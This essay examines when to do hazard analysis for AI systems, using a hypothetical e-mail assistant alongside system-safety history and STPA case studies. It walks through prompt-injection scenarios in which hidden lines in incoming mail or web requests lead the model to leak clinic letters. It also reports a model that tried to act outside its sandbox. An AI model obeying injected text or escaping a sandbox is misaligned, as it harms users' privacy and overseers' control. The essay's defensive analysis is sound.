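# When to analyse hazards in the design of AI systems

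## What hazard analysis is and when it can be done

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the states in which a system could cause harm and the ways those states can arise. Engineers developed it after the Second World War for missiles, aircraft, and nuclear and chemical plants. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study of machine learning in settings where errors can kill, lists eight steps in a safety assessment, with hazard analysis first and design fifth.

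That order suits a valve better than a large AI model. Engineers specify a valve and then build it, whereas the developers of a language model train it on a large body of text and then run tests to learn what it can do. So people disagree about when to search for hazards. Some want to do it before design, because early decisions rule out the best remedies. Others doubt that anyone can list a system's hazards before seeing how it behaves, and would start once the system is built. Still others would repeat the analysis at every stage.

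### The terms, applied to an e-mail assistant

Suppose a company builds an AI assistant that reads a user's e-mail and sends messages on the user's behalf. The assistant is built around a language model. Ordinary software searches the mailbox, passes messages to the model and sends whatever replies the model produces.

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as the theft of a user's medical correspondence. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when surrounding conditions are unfavourable. In this example, the hazard is that the assistant can send private messages to an address the user has not approved. This usually does no harm, but it leads to harm when combined with a condition outside the system, such as an incoming message with a hidden line asking for the last ten letters from the clinic. Engineers call such a line a prompt injection if the model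 wrongly treats it as an instruction.

A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to prevent the hazard. For example, the assistant must not be able to send mail to an unapproved address. A safeguard is any measure that enforces the constraint, whether built into the design or added to it. Retrofitting means adding a safeguard after the main design decisions are fixed, as when the company adds a confirmation window to an assistant that thousands of people already use.

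Definitions differ a little between fields. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) uses "mishap" where others use "loss", and defines it as unintentional death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Stolen letters fit this definition poorly, because theft is intentional and the harm it does is not clearly on the list. Nancy Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) uses a broader definition that covers any loss, including the failure of a mission. Security engineers deal with deliberate harm through threat modelling, the counterpart of hazard analysis, in which they consider who might attack a system, how, and why. For the e-mail assistant, hazard analysis works back from the stolen letters and threat modelling starts with the thief, but both lead to the same constraint.

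A hazard need not involve a fault. Leveson recounts an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added catalyst and as it was starting to increase the water flow. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, though every component had worked as specified. The assistant could lose the clinic letters in much the same way. An analyst who looked only for broken parts would miss this hazard, because the search function finds the letters, the model follows the text in its input, and the mail server delivers them.

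### When someone finds a hazard, and when someone builds the safeguard

Finding a hazard and acting on it are separate events, sometimes years apart, but people arguing about timing often treat them as one. Evidence that late safeguards work badly does not show that anyone could have found the hazard sooner. Even a long list of hazards drawn up before design protects people only if someone acts on it.

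In the simplest case, designers find a hazard early and build the safeguard early. The assistant's designers notice at the concept stage that it could send letters to strangers, so they let it only write drafts, which the user then sends. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) describes a real case from the design of the F-18 fighter. A safety engineer persuaded the programme's managers that a proposed rise in the temperature of a hot-air duct was a fire danger, and that a valve that closed when power failed would avoid a similar danger.

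Designers can also identify a hazard early but add the safeguard late. The same team might record the danger, ship the assistant with automatic sending because customers want it or because no reliable remedy exists yet, and add a confirmation step a year later. Until then, the hazard is known but uncontrolled. At one American missile silo, knowing about a hazard did not prevent an accident. Staff continued a test against the safety engineer's advice, although all the signs pointed to a dangerous concentration of oxygen, and the resulting fire destroyed the missile.

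Some hazards are found late and fixed by retrofit. For example, users of the released assistant discover that it obeys instructions in the footers of newsletters, and the company adds a filter. The Air Force Safety Agency describes a similar case with the PAVE LOW helicopter. A safety engineer found that a loss of voltage in one radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He checked with two other aircraft programmes that used the same system. The Air Force quickly barred all of these aircraft from certain low-level missions until it had corrected the equipment.

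Finally, a developer may find a hazard late and design the safeguard into the next version. The company leaves or patches the current assistant and builds a successor in which the component that reads strangers' mail cannot reach the function that sends mail. This combination matters more for AI than for most machinery, because developers plan one model while its predecessor is in use, so a hazard found late in the current model can still be found early enough to shape the design of the next.

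### The stages of an AI system's life

Developers can analyse an AI system at eight points, and different decisions harden after each.

| Stage | What an analyst can examine | What becomes hard to reverse afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Purpose, users, possible losses; no model exists | The promise to customers, such as an assistant that acts without asking |
| Choice of data | Sources, gaps, private or dangerous material | What the model learns from; taking material out later may mean training again |
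| Pre-training (the long first training on general data) | Partly trained versions and their early abilities | The model's size, structure and general knowledge, and the money spent on them |
| Post-training (later training that shapes behaviour) | Behaviour under test | Habits such as whose instructions the model follows; fresh training can disturb behaviour that earlier tests covered |
| Connection to tools | The model together with its permissions and outside data | Interfaces and permissions that other software comes to rely on |
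| Internal use | Real work by the developer's own staff | Working routines, and any message the assistant has already sent |
| Release | Use by strangers, attackers among them | Public access; a developer who publishes the model itself cannot recall the copies |
| Operation | Logs, incidents, changes in the surroundings | Customers' dependence on the system, and losses that have already happened |

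Some design decisions are easier to change than others. A developer can change a permission in an afternoon, and repeating post-training costs far less than repeating pre-training. The choice of data deserves particular attention. In conventional engineering, a specification states what a component must do. The National Academies observe that for a component that learns, the data take over that role, and the specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. One result is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the cases that arrive in use. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital for military veterans, where conditions that were rare in training are common. An analyst can ask at the data stage which patients are missing, but the National Academies add that other hazards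 become apparent only when the system operates in the real world.

How early a hazard analysis can be done also depends on the method. Under the Department of Defense standard, a programme may start with a preliminary list of hazards when the system is little more than an idea, then go on to separate analyses of the subsystems, the whole system, and its operation and support. Lewis and Haug point out in *The System Safety Handbook* that failure modes and effects analysis, a common technique that traces the effects of each part's failure, has to wait until designers have chosen the parts. Some newer methods need less design detail. Leveson (2020) says in *Safety III* that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints, can begin before the design is complete.

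### The order of preference for safeguards

Once analysts find a hazard, engineers must choose what to do about it. MIL-STD-882E ranks five options from most to least effective, and an engineer should move down the list only when the higher option is not feasible or does not do enough. The 2012 edition is still in use, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cites it in a May 2026 safety supplement. The five options are listed below, each with an example from the e-mail assistant.

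1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. The assistant has no function for sending mail.
2. Alter the design so that a mishap is less likely or less severe. The assistant can send, but it can open only the messages in one folder.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the sequence of events. A separate program stops any outgoing message that contains medical or bank details.
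4. Provide warning devices. A notice appears when the assistant writes to a new address.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The manual tells users to check the "sent" folder every evening.

"Training" in the last option means training people. Training a model to ignore suspicious instructions changes the system, so it fits better under design alteration. It lowers the chance of a mishap but does not remove the hazard. Developers also cannot easily prove how much it lowers that chance. According to the National Academies, formal proofs of robustness do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

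The way the Department of Defense grades risk shows the difference between the first option and the rest. Engineers give each hazard a severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and a probability, from frequent to improbable, and a matrix combines these into a risk level. A catastrophic hazard rates as a medium risk even when a mishap is improbable. Engineers can remove a hazard from the matrix only when it no longer exists, and under the standard, training, warnings and protective equipment expressly do not count as eliminating it. For the two most severe categories, engineers should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone.

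Eliminating a hazard is mostly an early option because it means choosing another design, which is easy only while the design is still open. Leveson reported in 2003 that analysts in the chemical industry often examined a plant late in design or after construction, when the only alternative to costly changes was to add protective devices. She argues in *Safety III* that a timely analysis lets builders avoid a hazardous material, use less of it, or keep it at a lower temperature or pressure. Her white paper also repeats an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions affecting safety are made in the first phases of a project. The estimate comes from a 1980 book, long before modern machine learning, so for AI it supports the general case for early analysis but not the specific percentages.

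The rule is less strict for software. The company can switch off its assistant's sending function years after release, which eliminates the hazard about as thoroughly as a decision at the concept stage. But doing so also takes away what its customers bought. If the designers had offered a drafting tool from the start, customers would not have come to rely on automatic replies.

### From fly-fix-fly to system safety

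The preference for analysing hazards early in design came largely from military aviation and missiles. Before then, the usual method was "fly-fix-fly", which Lewis and Haug connect with flying an aircraft round a circuit, repairing whatever broke, and flying it again. In its more developed form, investigators reconstructed the causes of an accident, engineers changed the design, and the lesson eventually entered standards and regulations. This was good at preventing a second accident with the same cause, but it could not prevent the first.

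Objections date from at least 1946. The Air Force Safety Agency recounts that in January Amos Wood called for "continuous focus of safety in design" at a meeting of aeronautical engineers, and that in September William Stieglitz argued that manufacturers must build safety into aircraft just as they build in performance and structural integrity. Leveson reports that the US Air Force still lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and that 8,547 people died. These losses were usually blamed on pilot error.

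The United States built its first ballistic missiles under intense political pressure, with no one specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system, and problems at the boundaries between components went unnoticed until it was too late. Within 18 months of the Atlas F missile entering service, four of the 71 had blown up in their silos during testing. In one silo, the designers had planned the lift's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it. During an exercise, the crew also had to lower the fuelled missile, and the drive mechanism failed over the last five feet. The designers could have found this hazard before the silo was built by listing the occasions on which the lift would carry a fuelled missile.

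The Atlas F's hazards were found late, and repairing the whole system would have cost so much that the United States retired it, brought forward its successor, the Minuteman, and addressed the hazards in that design. In 1962 the Air Force's missile division published the first military specification for system safety, which means identifying and controlling hazards throughout a system's life. The Minuteman was the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. The specification already ranked safeguards in four steps: design, safety devices, warning devices and special procedures. The Department of Defense required such programmes on all development contracts from 1966 and issued the first MIL-STD-882 in 1969. NASA adopted the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

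The benefit has been harder to measure. The Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. The F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, suffered 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, and the F-14, whose airframe had one, suffered 5.77. The agency concedes that this proves little, since the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions.

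Fly-fix-fly also survived. In 2003 Leveson attributed part of the safety of airliners to a careful form of it, which works because their basic designs change so slowly that past accidents remain a good guide. In *Safety III* she is more critical. She writes that it belonged to the years before a science of flight existed, and that today it is the main approach only for very new concepts, where engineers experiment with test pilots and wind tunnels to avoid endangering the public. Language models seem closer to these new concepts than to airliners, because their designs change from year to year and developers have no theory of their behaviour comparable to aerodynamics. By Leveson's reasoning, developers may therefore have to learn by experiment, but they need a way to do so without endangering the public.

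## The case for analysing hazards before design

Before a company has an e-mail assistant to test, it already knows whose e-mail the assistant will handle, who else can write to the mailbox, and which losses its customers would not accept. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hold that this is enough to begin a hazard analysis. They argue that if analysts wait for a detailed design, the most effective safeguards may no longer be available.

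### Why a list of parts is not enough

In traditional hazard analysis, analysts examine each component of a system separately, estimate how often it fails, and combine the results. In a handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) list the assumptions behind this approach: the components operate independently, they behave the same way alone as they do in the system, there are no feedback loops among them, and their interactions can be studied two components at a time. An object's weight meets these conditions because it is the sum of the weights of its parts, but safety often does not, especially once software connects the parts.

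One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software engineers had the program start early to even out the load on the processor, so it registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. As in the accident at the English chemical reactor, no component had failed.

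Leveson and Thomas call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way components interact. To study these interactions, an analyst needs to know who or what controls each part of the system. Designers can describe that long before they have the list of parts that failure-based methods need, so analysis can begin before that list exists. In *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, Fleming and Leveson say the main barrier to designing safety in from the start is that existing tools perform poorly at the concept stage.

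In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies the same view to machine learning and discusses software that predicts where crimes will occur. Its developers may adjust the model until the predictions satisfy a statistical measure of fairness. But police officers still decide how to act on the predictions, and they may go on making more arrests in neighbourhoods that are already heavily policed. Developers then train the next model on data that includes those arrests. To find this hazard, analysts have to include the source of the data and the conduct of the police in the system they study, which they can do before anyone has trained a model.

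### Choosing an architecture with safety in view

A system's architecture is its main components and the connections between them. Engineers usually settle it early, after trade studies in which they compare candidate designs on qualities such as cost and performance. Safety belongs in that comparison, but Dulac and Leveson wrote in *Incorporating safety risk in early system architecture trade studies* (2009) that existing techniques could not assess it early enough to be useful. They proposed a form of preliminary hazard analysis that engineers could do before choosing a design, while they could still change decisions that would later be irreversible.

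With NASA funding, Dulac and Leveson tried the approach on concepts for the agency's new space exploration programme. Their study is evidence that analysts can consider safety when choosing between architectures that exist only on paper. It is much harder to establish whether analysts judge those architectures correctly, because nobody builds and flies the rejected ones.

Analysis and design continue together after the architecture is chosen. Leveson's *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* (2018) describes how analysts write general safety requirements at the concept stage, use them to help shape the architecture, and refine them with each further decision. This is called safety-guided or safety-driven design. *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission*, by Owens, Herring and colleagues, including two co-authors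 from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, applies it to a spacecraft.

### The e-mail assistant in four steps

This work is based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The company can complete all four steps for the e-mail assistant before choosing a model.

Analysts first decide what they want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas advise them to list the stakeholders, ask what each one values, and turn each value into a loss. The assistant's user values privacy, so one loss is the exposure of private correspondence, which would also harm the clinic that wrote the medical letters. The user values money and reputation too, and a message sent in the user's name could damage either.

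Analysts then name the hazards that lead to these losses. A hazard should describe a state of the whole system that the designers can do something about. It should not mention a component or use the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem. More than about seven to ten hazards usually means too much detail. By these rules, the hazard here is that private data reaches someone the user did not choose. This wording covers an e-mail, a calendar invitation or a shared file, whichever the company ends up offering. "The model obeys a prompt injection" is one cause of this hazard, and an analyst who started from it might overlook others.

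Analysts invert the hazard to get a safety constraint, such as that private data must reach only people the user has chosen. They also write constraints in case the hazard occurs anyway. If a letter goes to the wrong person, the company must be able to detect this and limit the damage. Leveson and Thomas advise against specifying a solution in these constraints, because analysts could then overlook a better one.

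The second step is to draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. The usual example is a heating system. A person sets a thermostat, the thermostat switches a boiler on or off, and the room temperature provides the feedback. The diagrams can be small. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that a typical one at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. In one real case, a four-box diagram was enough to show that a controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions.

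In the diagram for the e-mail assistant, the user is at the top and can give tasks, approve them or cancel them. The assistant, in the middle, searches the mailbox, opens messages, selects recipients and sends mail. The mail service, at the bottom, delivers outgoing messages and supplies incoming ones as feedback. Strangers who write to the user have no authority over the assistant, but their words reach it as feedback whenever it opens a message. If a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's words as one stretch of text, it can treat the stranger's words as a command. The designers therefore need to add a requirement that the system keep track of which text came from the user and which came from incoming mail.

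In the third step, analysts ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. STPA has four kinds of unsafe control action, and each one gives a requirement for the assistant.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example in the e-mail assistant | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The assistant does not hold back a message to a person the user never chose | The system must hold every such message |
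| The action is wrong | The assistant sends the clinic letters to an address it found in an incoming message | Text from incoming mail may not determine recipients |
| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant sends the letters before the user has settled who should get them | Sending must wait for the user's choice |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The user lets the assistant send bank statements to an accountant for one tax return, and it goes on sending them for years | Permission must end with the task |

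The requirement in the second row has the largest effect on the design, and it can be derived in a few lines. Private data may go only to people the user has chosen. Other people write the incoming mail, so if its text could determine a recipient, someone other than the user would be choosing who receives the data. This derivation does not depend on the model's size or training, or on how often the model follows hidden instructions.

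In the fourth step, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not be carried out properly. Google's engineers look for faults in the controller's decisions, its feedback, the path an action takes to the controlled process, and the process itself. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google illustrate the danger of bad feedback in a 2024 USENIX article. One of the company's programs reduced the computing quota of any service that regularly used less than its share. In 2021 it received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified no one, and the change caused a significant outage when it took effect. Google's engineers had given much attention to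 the quota calculation but understood the feedback less well.

Each of the four places yields a scenario for the assistant:

- **Decisions.** The model treats a hidden line as an instruction and produces an attacker's address. The component that reads mail must therefore have no means of setting the recipient.
- **Feedback.** The user asks the assistant to write to "Dr Shah", and it looks up the name in the mailbox, where an attacker has sent a message under that name. The assistant must take addresses only from an address book that incoming mail cannot change.
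- **Path.** The user cancels a message that is already waiting in a queue, and it goes out anyway. Cancelling must also remove the message from the queue.
- **Process.** The mail service follows an old forwarding rule and copies the letters to a third person. The system must check for such rules before it sends private data.

### How one constraint changes the architecture

The simplest design for the assistant is a single model that receives the user's request, reads the mailbox, and calls a function that sends a given text to a given address. The constraint on recipients rules out this design, because the address would come from a model that has just read mail from strangers.

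A design that satisfies the constraint splits the work between two components. The first receives only the user's request and uses it, along with the address book, to fix the recipient before the system opens any mail. The second, built around a language model, reads the mail and drafts the message. Ordinary code then combines their outputs and accepts a recipient only from the first component. An instruction hidden in a newsletter can still spoil the draft, but it cannot change who receives it.

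Working through the design on paper also exposes awkward cases. A reply normally goes to an address in the incoming message, so a strict reading of the constraint would forbid replies. The designers might allow them because the user chose which message to answer. But a sender can have replies go to a different address, so the assistant would have to show the user where the reply will go. A request such as "send the slides to everyone who asked for them" is harder, because only the incoming messages show who asked. The assistant would have to list those people for the user to approve. A company that learns this at the concept stage can decide not to promise fully automatic replies.

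The division also leaves a gap. Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer a message from the accountant, and a hidden line in that message causes the model to include the clinic letters. The user meant the accountant to receive tax papers, not medical ones. The designers therefore need to limit which folders the assistant may open for each task. They will also have to measure how much less useful all these restrictions make the assistant.

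Now suppose the company launches the single-model design and discovers the hazard a year later. By then, customers have set up standing instructions, such as forwarding each invoice to whatever address the supplier gives. Other companies' programs pass recipients to the assistant inside ordinary text. The company can still divide the assistant into two components, but that would break these instructions and programs, and the company would have to repeat much of its testing. It can also turn off sending altogether.

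While it decides, the company will probably turn to quicker measures. A filter can catch some hidden instructions, and further training can make the model less likely to follow them, but both still allow incoming text to influence who receives a message. A confirmation window only helps if users keep reading it after it has appeared many times. A stronger quick measure is ordinary code that blocks messages to any address the user has never written to, because it works regardless of what the model produces. However, it would also block legitimate messages to new contacts, and it would not stop the clinic letters from going to the wrong existing contact.

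So the company can still adopt the better architecture, but it has to weigh it against a product people already depend on. No remedy will recover the letters that went astray in the first year.

### Google's trial on road closures

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). The company has described its analysis of an unbuilt system that would receive lists of closed roads from an outside supplier and publish the closures on Google Maps. In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of a Google podcast, Klein, a reliability engineer, says that everyone who looked at the design had approved it. He asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA first.

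The engineers found about three problems in that session and asked for another session. Altogether, five engineers spent about 27 hours and found seven design flaws, although they analysed only about 20 percent of the control structure. The 27 hours included the repairs, which took little work because the engineers only had to rewrite the design document.

Klein and his colleagues explain one of the flaws. The hazard was that Google Maps would not match the supplier's list of closures. One component was to compare each new list with the previous one and add any closure that appeared only in the new list. Suppose 25th Street first appears in the second list, but the attempt to add it to the map fails. The third list also contains 25th Street, so the component finds no difference and never tries again. Drivers then follow the map into a closed street. The designers had assumed that the previous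 list always matched the map. In the revised control structure, the component receives feedback about the closures actually on the map.

Klein and colleagues compare 26 hours of engineers' work with the months they estimate the repairs would have taken if the flaws had emerged in operation. The estimate is hypothetical and comes from engineers who promote STPA within Google. No second team examined the same design with another method, and testing might have caught some of the flaws before launch. But the design had already passed review, which suggests that the analysis found problems that ordinary review at Google can miss.

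Google has since used the method more widely. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report in the USENIX article that analyses of some of the company's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and revealed hundreds of scenarios that could have led to trouble. Google could fix these with quick repairs and planned engineering work before they caused an outage. This is useful evidence for the method, but weaker evidence for using it before design, because a system that needs quick repairs usually already exists.

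The method is also hard to pass on. Holthaus, who helps train Google's staff in it, writes that engineers struggle to find the right level of abstraction for a control structure, even in a two-day workshop. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

### Early analysis for AI products and AI research

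Few developers of machine-learning products use hazard analysis outside fields such as aviation and self-driving cars. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers should use it even for products that look harmless. The paper points out that when developers call a harm unintended, they mean that they did not anticipate it, though they may have been able to.

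Its example is a chat assistant that recommends walking trails, based on an existing product that combines a language model with a database of routes. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to help with each step of a modified STPA. They considered 20 stakeholder groups, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails, and derived 145 losses. These led to 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The language model could produce hazards for all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It also helped suggest 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard.

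Some of the results were useful. The researchers had planned a dashboard for an operator to monitor the assistant, and the analysis showed that the operator might not look at it or might tire of false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false ones, and a monthly check with the operator. They also found hazards they say they would otherwise have missed, such as the assistant recommending a trail during dangerous conditions.

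The example also shows how difficult such a broad search is, and Hong and colleagues admit that the work quickly became unmanageable. They pursued three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, no monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent. Dangerous trail conditions were on the list but not among the three. A missing dashboard would not count as a hazard under Leveson and Thomas's rules, because it is an absent safeguard and not a state that leads to loss. A language model can quickly produce a long list, but people still have to decide which hazards matter. Because the researchers started from an existing application, they show more clearly that the method suits this kind of product than that it helps to use it before design.

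Dobbe discusses a more serious case, in which a Tesla driving with its Autopilot feature failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway in May 2016, and the driver died. US investigators found that the car's systems could not identify the crossing lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests that such a car must either detect predictable situations like this one or use its vision system only where its errors cannot create a hazard. Designers could write that constraint without knowing which images would cause the vision system to fail. However, Dobbe was working from the accident report, and a constraint that is easy to state after an accident may not have occurred to anyone at the start of the design.

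In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022) argue for starting even earlier, before anyone has planned the system. They focus on existential risks, which they define as risks that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They say early safety work can have founder effects, a term biologists use when a few individuals establish a new population and their traits remain common among the descendants. In AI research, the equivalent would be later researchers inheriting the first methods, tests and habits.

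Their reasons resemble Leveson's. They cite a similar estimate, that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions are made early, and note that adding safety features late costs more. In some cases it is infeasible, and developers must then release the system without the features or not at all. Early research can also make safeguards cheaper, so that future developers are more willing to include them. Decision-makers in a crisis tend to use whatever ideas are already available, so it also helps to have tested ones ready.

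Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has encountered before. They believe that its techniques are more mature because researchers began to study it for modern neural networks several years before the paper appeared, and that these techniques might one day be reliable enough for regulators to require. That is plausible, though nobody can observe how the field would have developed with a later start. Founder effects can also preserve mistakes, because if the first researchers settle on a poor test of safety, their successors may spend years improving scores on it.

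### The limits of what analysts can foresee

A common objection is that an early analysis finds only what the analysts can imagine. STPA does depend on people at the outset. When the podcast's host asked, Klein agreed that someone first had to think of the loss, which in that case was drivers being sent down a closed road.

Defenders of the method reply that losses are the easiest part to imagine. A complex system can fail in a great many ways, but stakeholders can usually name the few outcomes they would not accept. Analysts then work backwards from those outcomes with a fixed set of questions, so they do not have to think of each cause unaided. Leveson and Thomas also say that STPA can reveal dangers that engineers used to discover only in operation. In every comparison they know of, it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more. In some cases, only STPA found the cause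 of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. These claims come from STPA's developers, and the handbook supports them only with a general reference to workshop presentations.

For the e-mail assistant, the reply is largely convincing. The designers only need to foresee that e-mails might go to the wrong person, not every trick that could cause this, such as white text on a white background or instructions hidden in the footer of a newsletter. Preventing incoming text from determining a recipient also protects against tricks that nobody has invented yet, provided that they depend on changing the recipient.

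The reply is weaker if the control structure is incomplete. If the company later lets the assistant load pictures from the web, an attacker could get the model to request a picture from an address that contains part of a clinic letter. The attacker's server would then receive the data without any e-mail being sent. The original hazard covers this loss, but the analysts will find the scenario only if they add the new connection to their diagram. The risk of missing a scenario is greater for an assistant that can write and run its own programs, because its designers cannot list in advance everything those programs might do. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise their hazards as they learn more. In practice the analysis may never be finished, even for ordinary software. Klein says that teams at Google rarely have time to finish one, usually because the first fifth gives them so much to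 fix.

Machine learning also weakens the fourth step. Google's engineers can look in a program's code for reasons it might make an unsafe decision, and Holthaus says that STPA narrows the search from millions of lines to a few hundred. A language model has no such lines to inspect. Analysts can list "the model selects the wrong letter" as a scenario, but they cannot work out from a design document when it will happen or how often.

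They can sometimes make the answer less important by keeping a decision away from the model, as the divided assistant does with recipients. This does not work for every hazard. Suppose the assistant summarises a letter from the clinic and leaves out a change in the dose of a medicine. The designers could have written a constraint on the first day that a summary must not omit anything the patient needs to act on. But the model reads the letter and writes the summary, so rearranging the other components cannot ensure that it gets the dose right. The developers have to run the model to learn which letters it summarises badly.

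## The case for learning hazards from the built system

The developers of the e-mail assistant's language model chose the training data, the size of the model and the behaviour to reward, but its ability to summarise emerged from training, as did whatever makes it leave out a change of dose. People who would begin hazard analysis once a system exists use facts like these to argue that designers do not specify what a learned system can do, that users decide what it is for, and that safeguards against imagined hazards can miss the real ones.

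A hazard can appear even when only the model changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from outside systems. The new model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour.

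Users also add hazards when they put a system to new uses. Suppose the company sells its assistant to offices, and some customers start using it to keep track of an elderly parent's medicines. A poor summary that would have wasted a manager's afternoon can now put someone in hospital. The designers may have analysed the office product thoroughly without considering this use.

They may also have spent their effort on the wrong danger. If they worried most about rude replies, they might have built a tone filter, which would block some messages that were merely blunt and do nothing about the missing dose.

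### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave this position a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear, and recovering from them. His examples, which the blogger marhar (2007) reproduces from Reason magazine, come from medicine. A government that forbids the sale of certain drugs practises anticipation. An industry that keeps creating drugs for new diseases provides resilience, because nobody has to predict the next disease.

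Wildavsky holds that every safety choice means accepting one danger to avoid another, and that people find safer practices by taking risks. Banning a drug spares some patients its side effects but leaves others without treatment. Likewise, an assistant that can only write drafts protects the clinic letters, but a user who falls ill may miss a deadline that an automatic reply would have met.

Wildavsky considers resilience usually better, though he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His definitions suggest that anticipation requires a danger people can predict and a measure they know will prevent it, while resilience requires a first failure that leaves people with enough money, skill and time to respond. Neither strategy suits a danger that is both unpredictable and too large to survive. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and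 unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) found resilience and conventional risk analysis comparably suitable for threats of this sort. If he is right, supporters of resilience have to show both that a hazard is unknown and that people could recover from it.

AEI (2024), a Washington research institute that favours free markets, used the theory to oppose SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It argued that the bill rested on a belief that a government committee could choose the proper safety measures. That objection concerns who anticipates the hazards. A developer's own engineers know far more about their product than a committee does, and they could still analyse it early.

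Wildavsky's medical example also depends on having a variety of drugs. When one company's drug turns out to be harmful, doctors can often prescribe another company's. Many AI products may run on the same language model, so a single flaw in that model can affect them all, and their users may have no unaffected alternative.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is in wide use, and changing it is slow and expensive.

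Both sides can cite this dilemma. Supporters of early analysis point out that late changes are disruptive. For example, making the e-mail assistant safer would break standing instructions. Their opponents point out that too little is known early on, as with the assistant's summaries. Both are right, so the dilemma cannot settle the argument by itself.

The case for waiting depends on whether knowledge of the hazards grows faster than the difficulty of changing the system. If fifty volunteers can expose most of the assistant's mistakes in a month, the company loses little by waiting for the results, because hardly anyone depends on the product yet. It loses much more by waiting if a hazard appears only after millions of people have used the assistant for a year. The case for waiting can differ between hazards in the same product, as it does for the assistant's choice of recipients and its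 summaries.

### MS-DOS and the arrival of networks

People came to use MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system for early personal computers, in conditions that its original analysis did not cover. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the designers of MS-DOS worked from the requirements of the IBM PC in the early 1980s, when one person used each machine in isolation. Computers later came to have several users and, more importantly, people connected them to networks such as the internet. MS-DOS was unsuited to the new risks because it let any program read or change any file. This is tolerable on a machine that only its owner uses, but not on a network, where a stranger may control the program.

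A careful hazard analysis of the isolated PC could have missed all this, so the case seems to favour learning from use. Bliss and colleagues instead conclude from it that designers should look as far ahead as they can. They distinguish harms that nobody foresaw from harms that nobody could have foreseen. Some harms go unforeseen because companies reward employees for a product's benefits but give them little reason to look for its dangers, or because developers never talk to the people the product will affect. Computer networks already existed in the early 1980s, so someone could have asked what would happen when an office joined its PCs together. It is harder to say whether customers would have paid for protection that most of them did not yet need.

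An early safeguard can also protect against a danger that nobody has imagined. Bliss and colleagues give the example of a service that collects personal information only from users who explicitly agree. A thief who breaks into its central store finds less to steal, however he got in. The rule that incoming mail may not determine recipients gives the e-mail assistant similar protection. For MS-DOS, even writing down the assumption "one user, no network" would have helped, because later engineers would have known when to repeat the analysis.

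### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

A developer can try to escape Collingridge's dilemma by letting a few people use a system before many depend on it. OpenAI's version, which it calls "iterative deployment", is to release systems in stages and use what it learns at each stage to make the next one safer.

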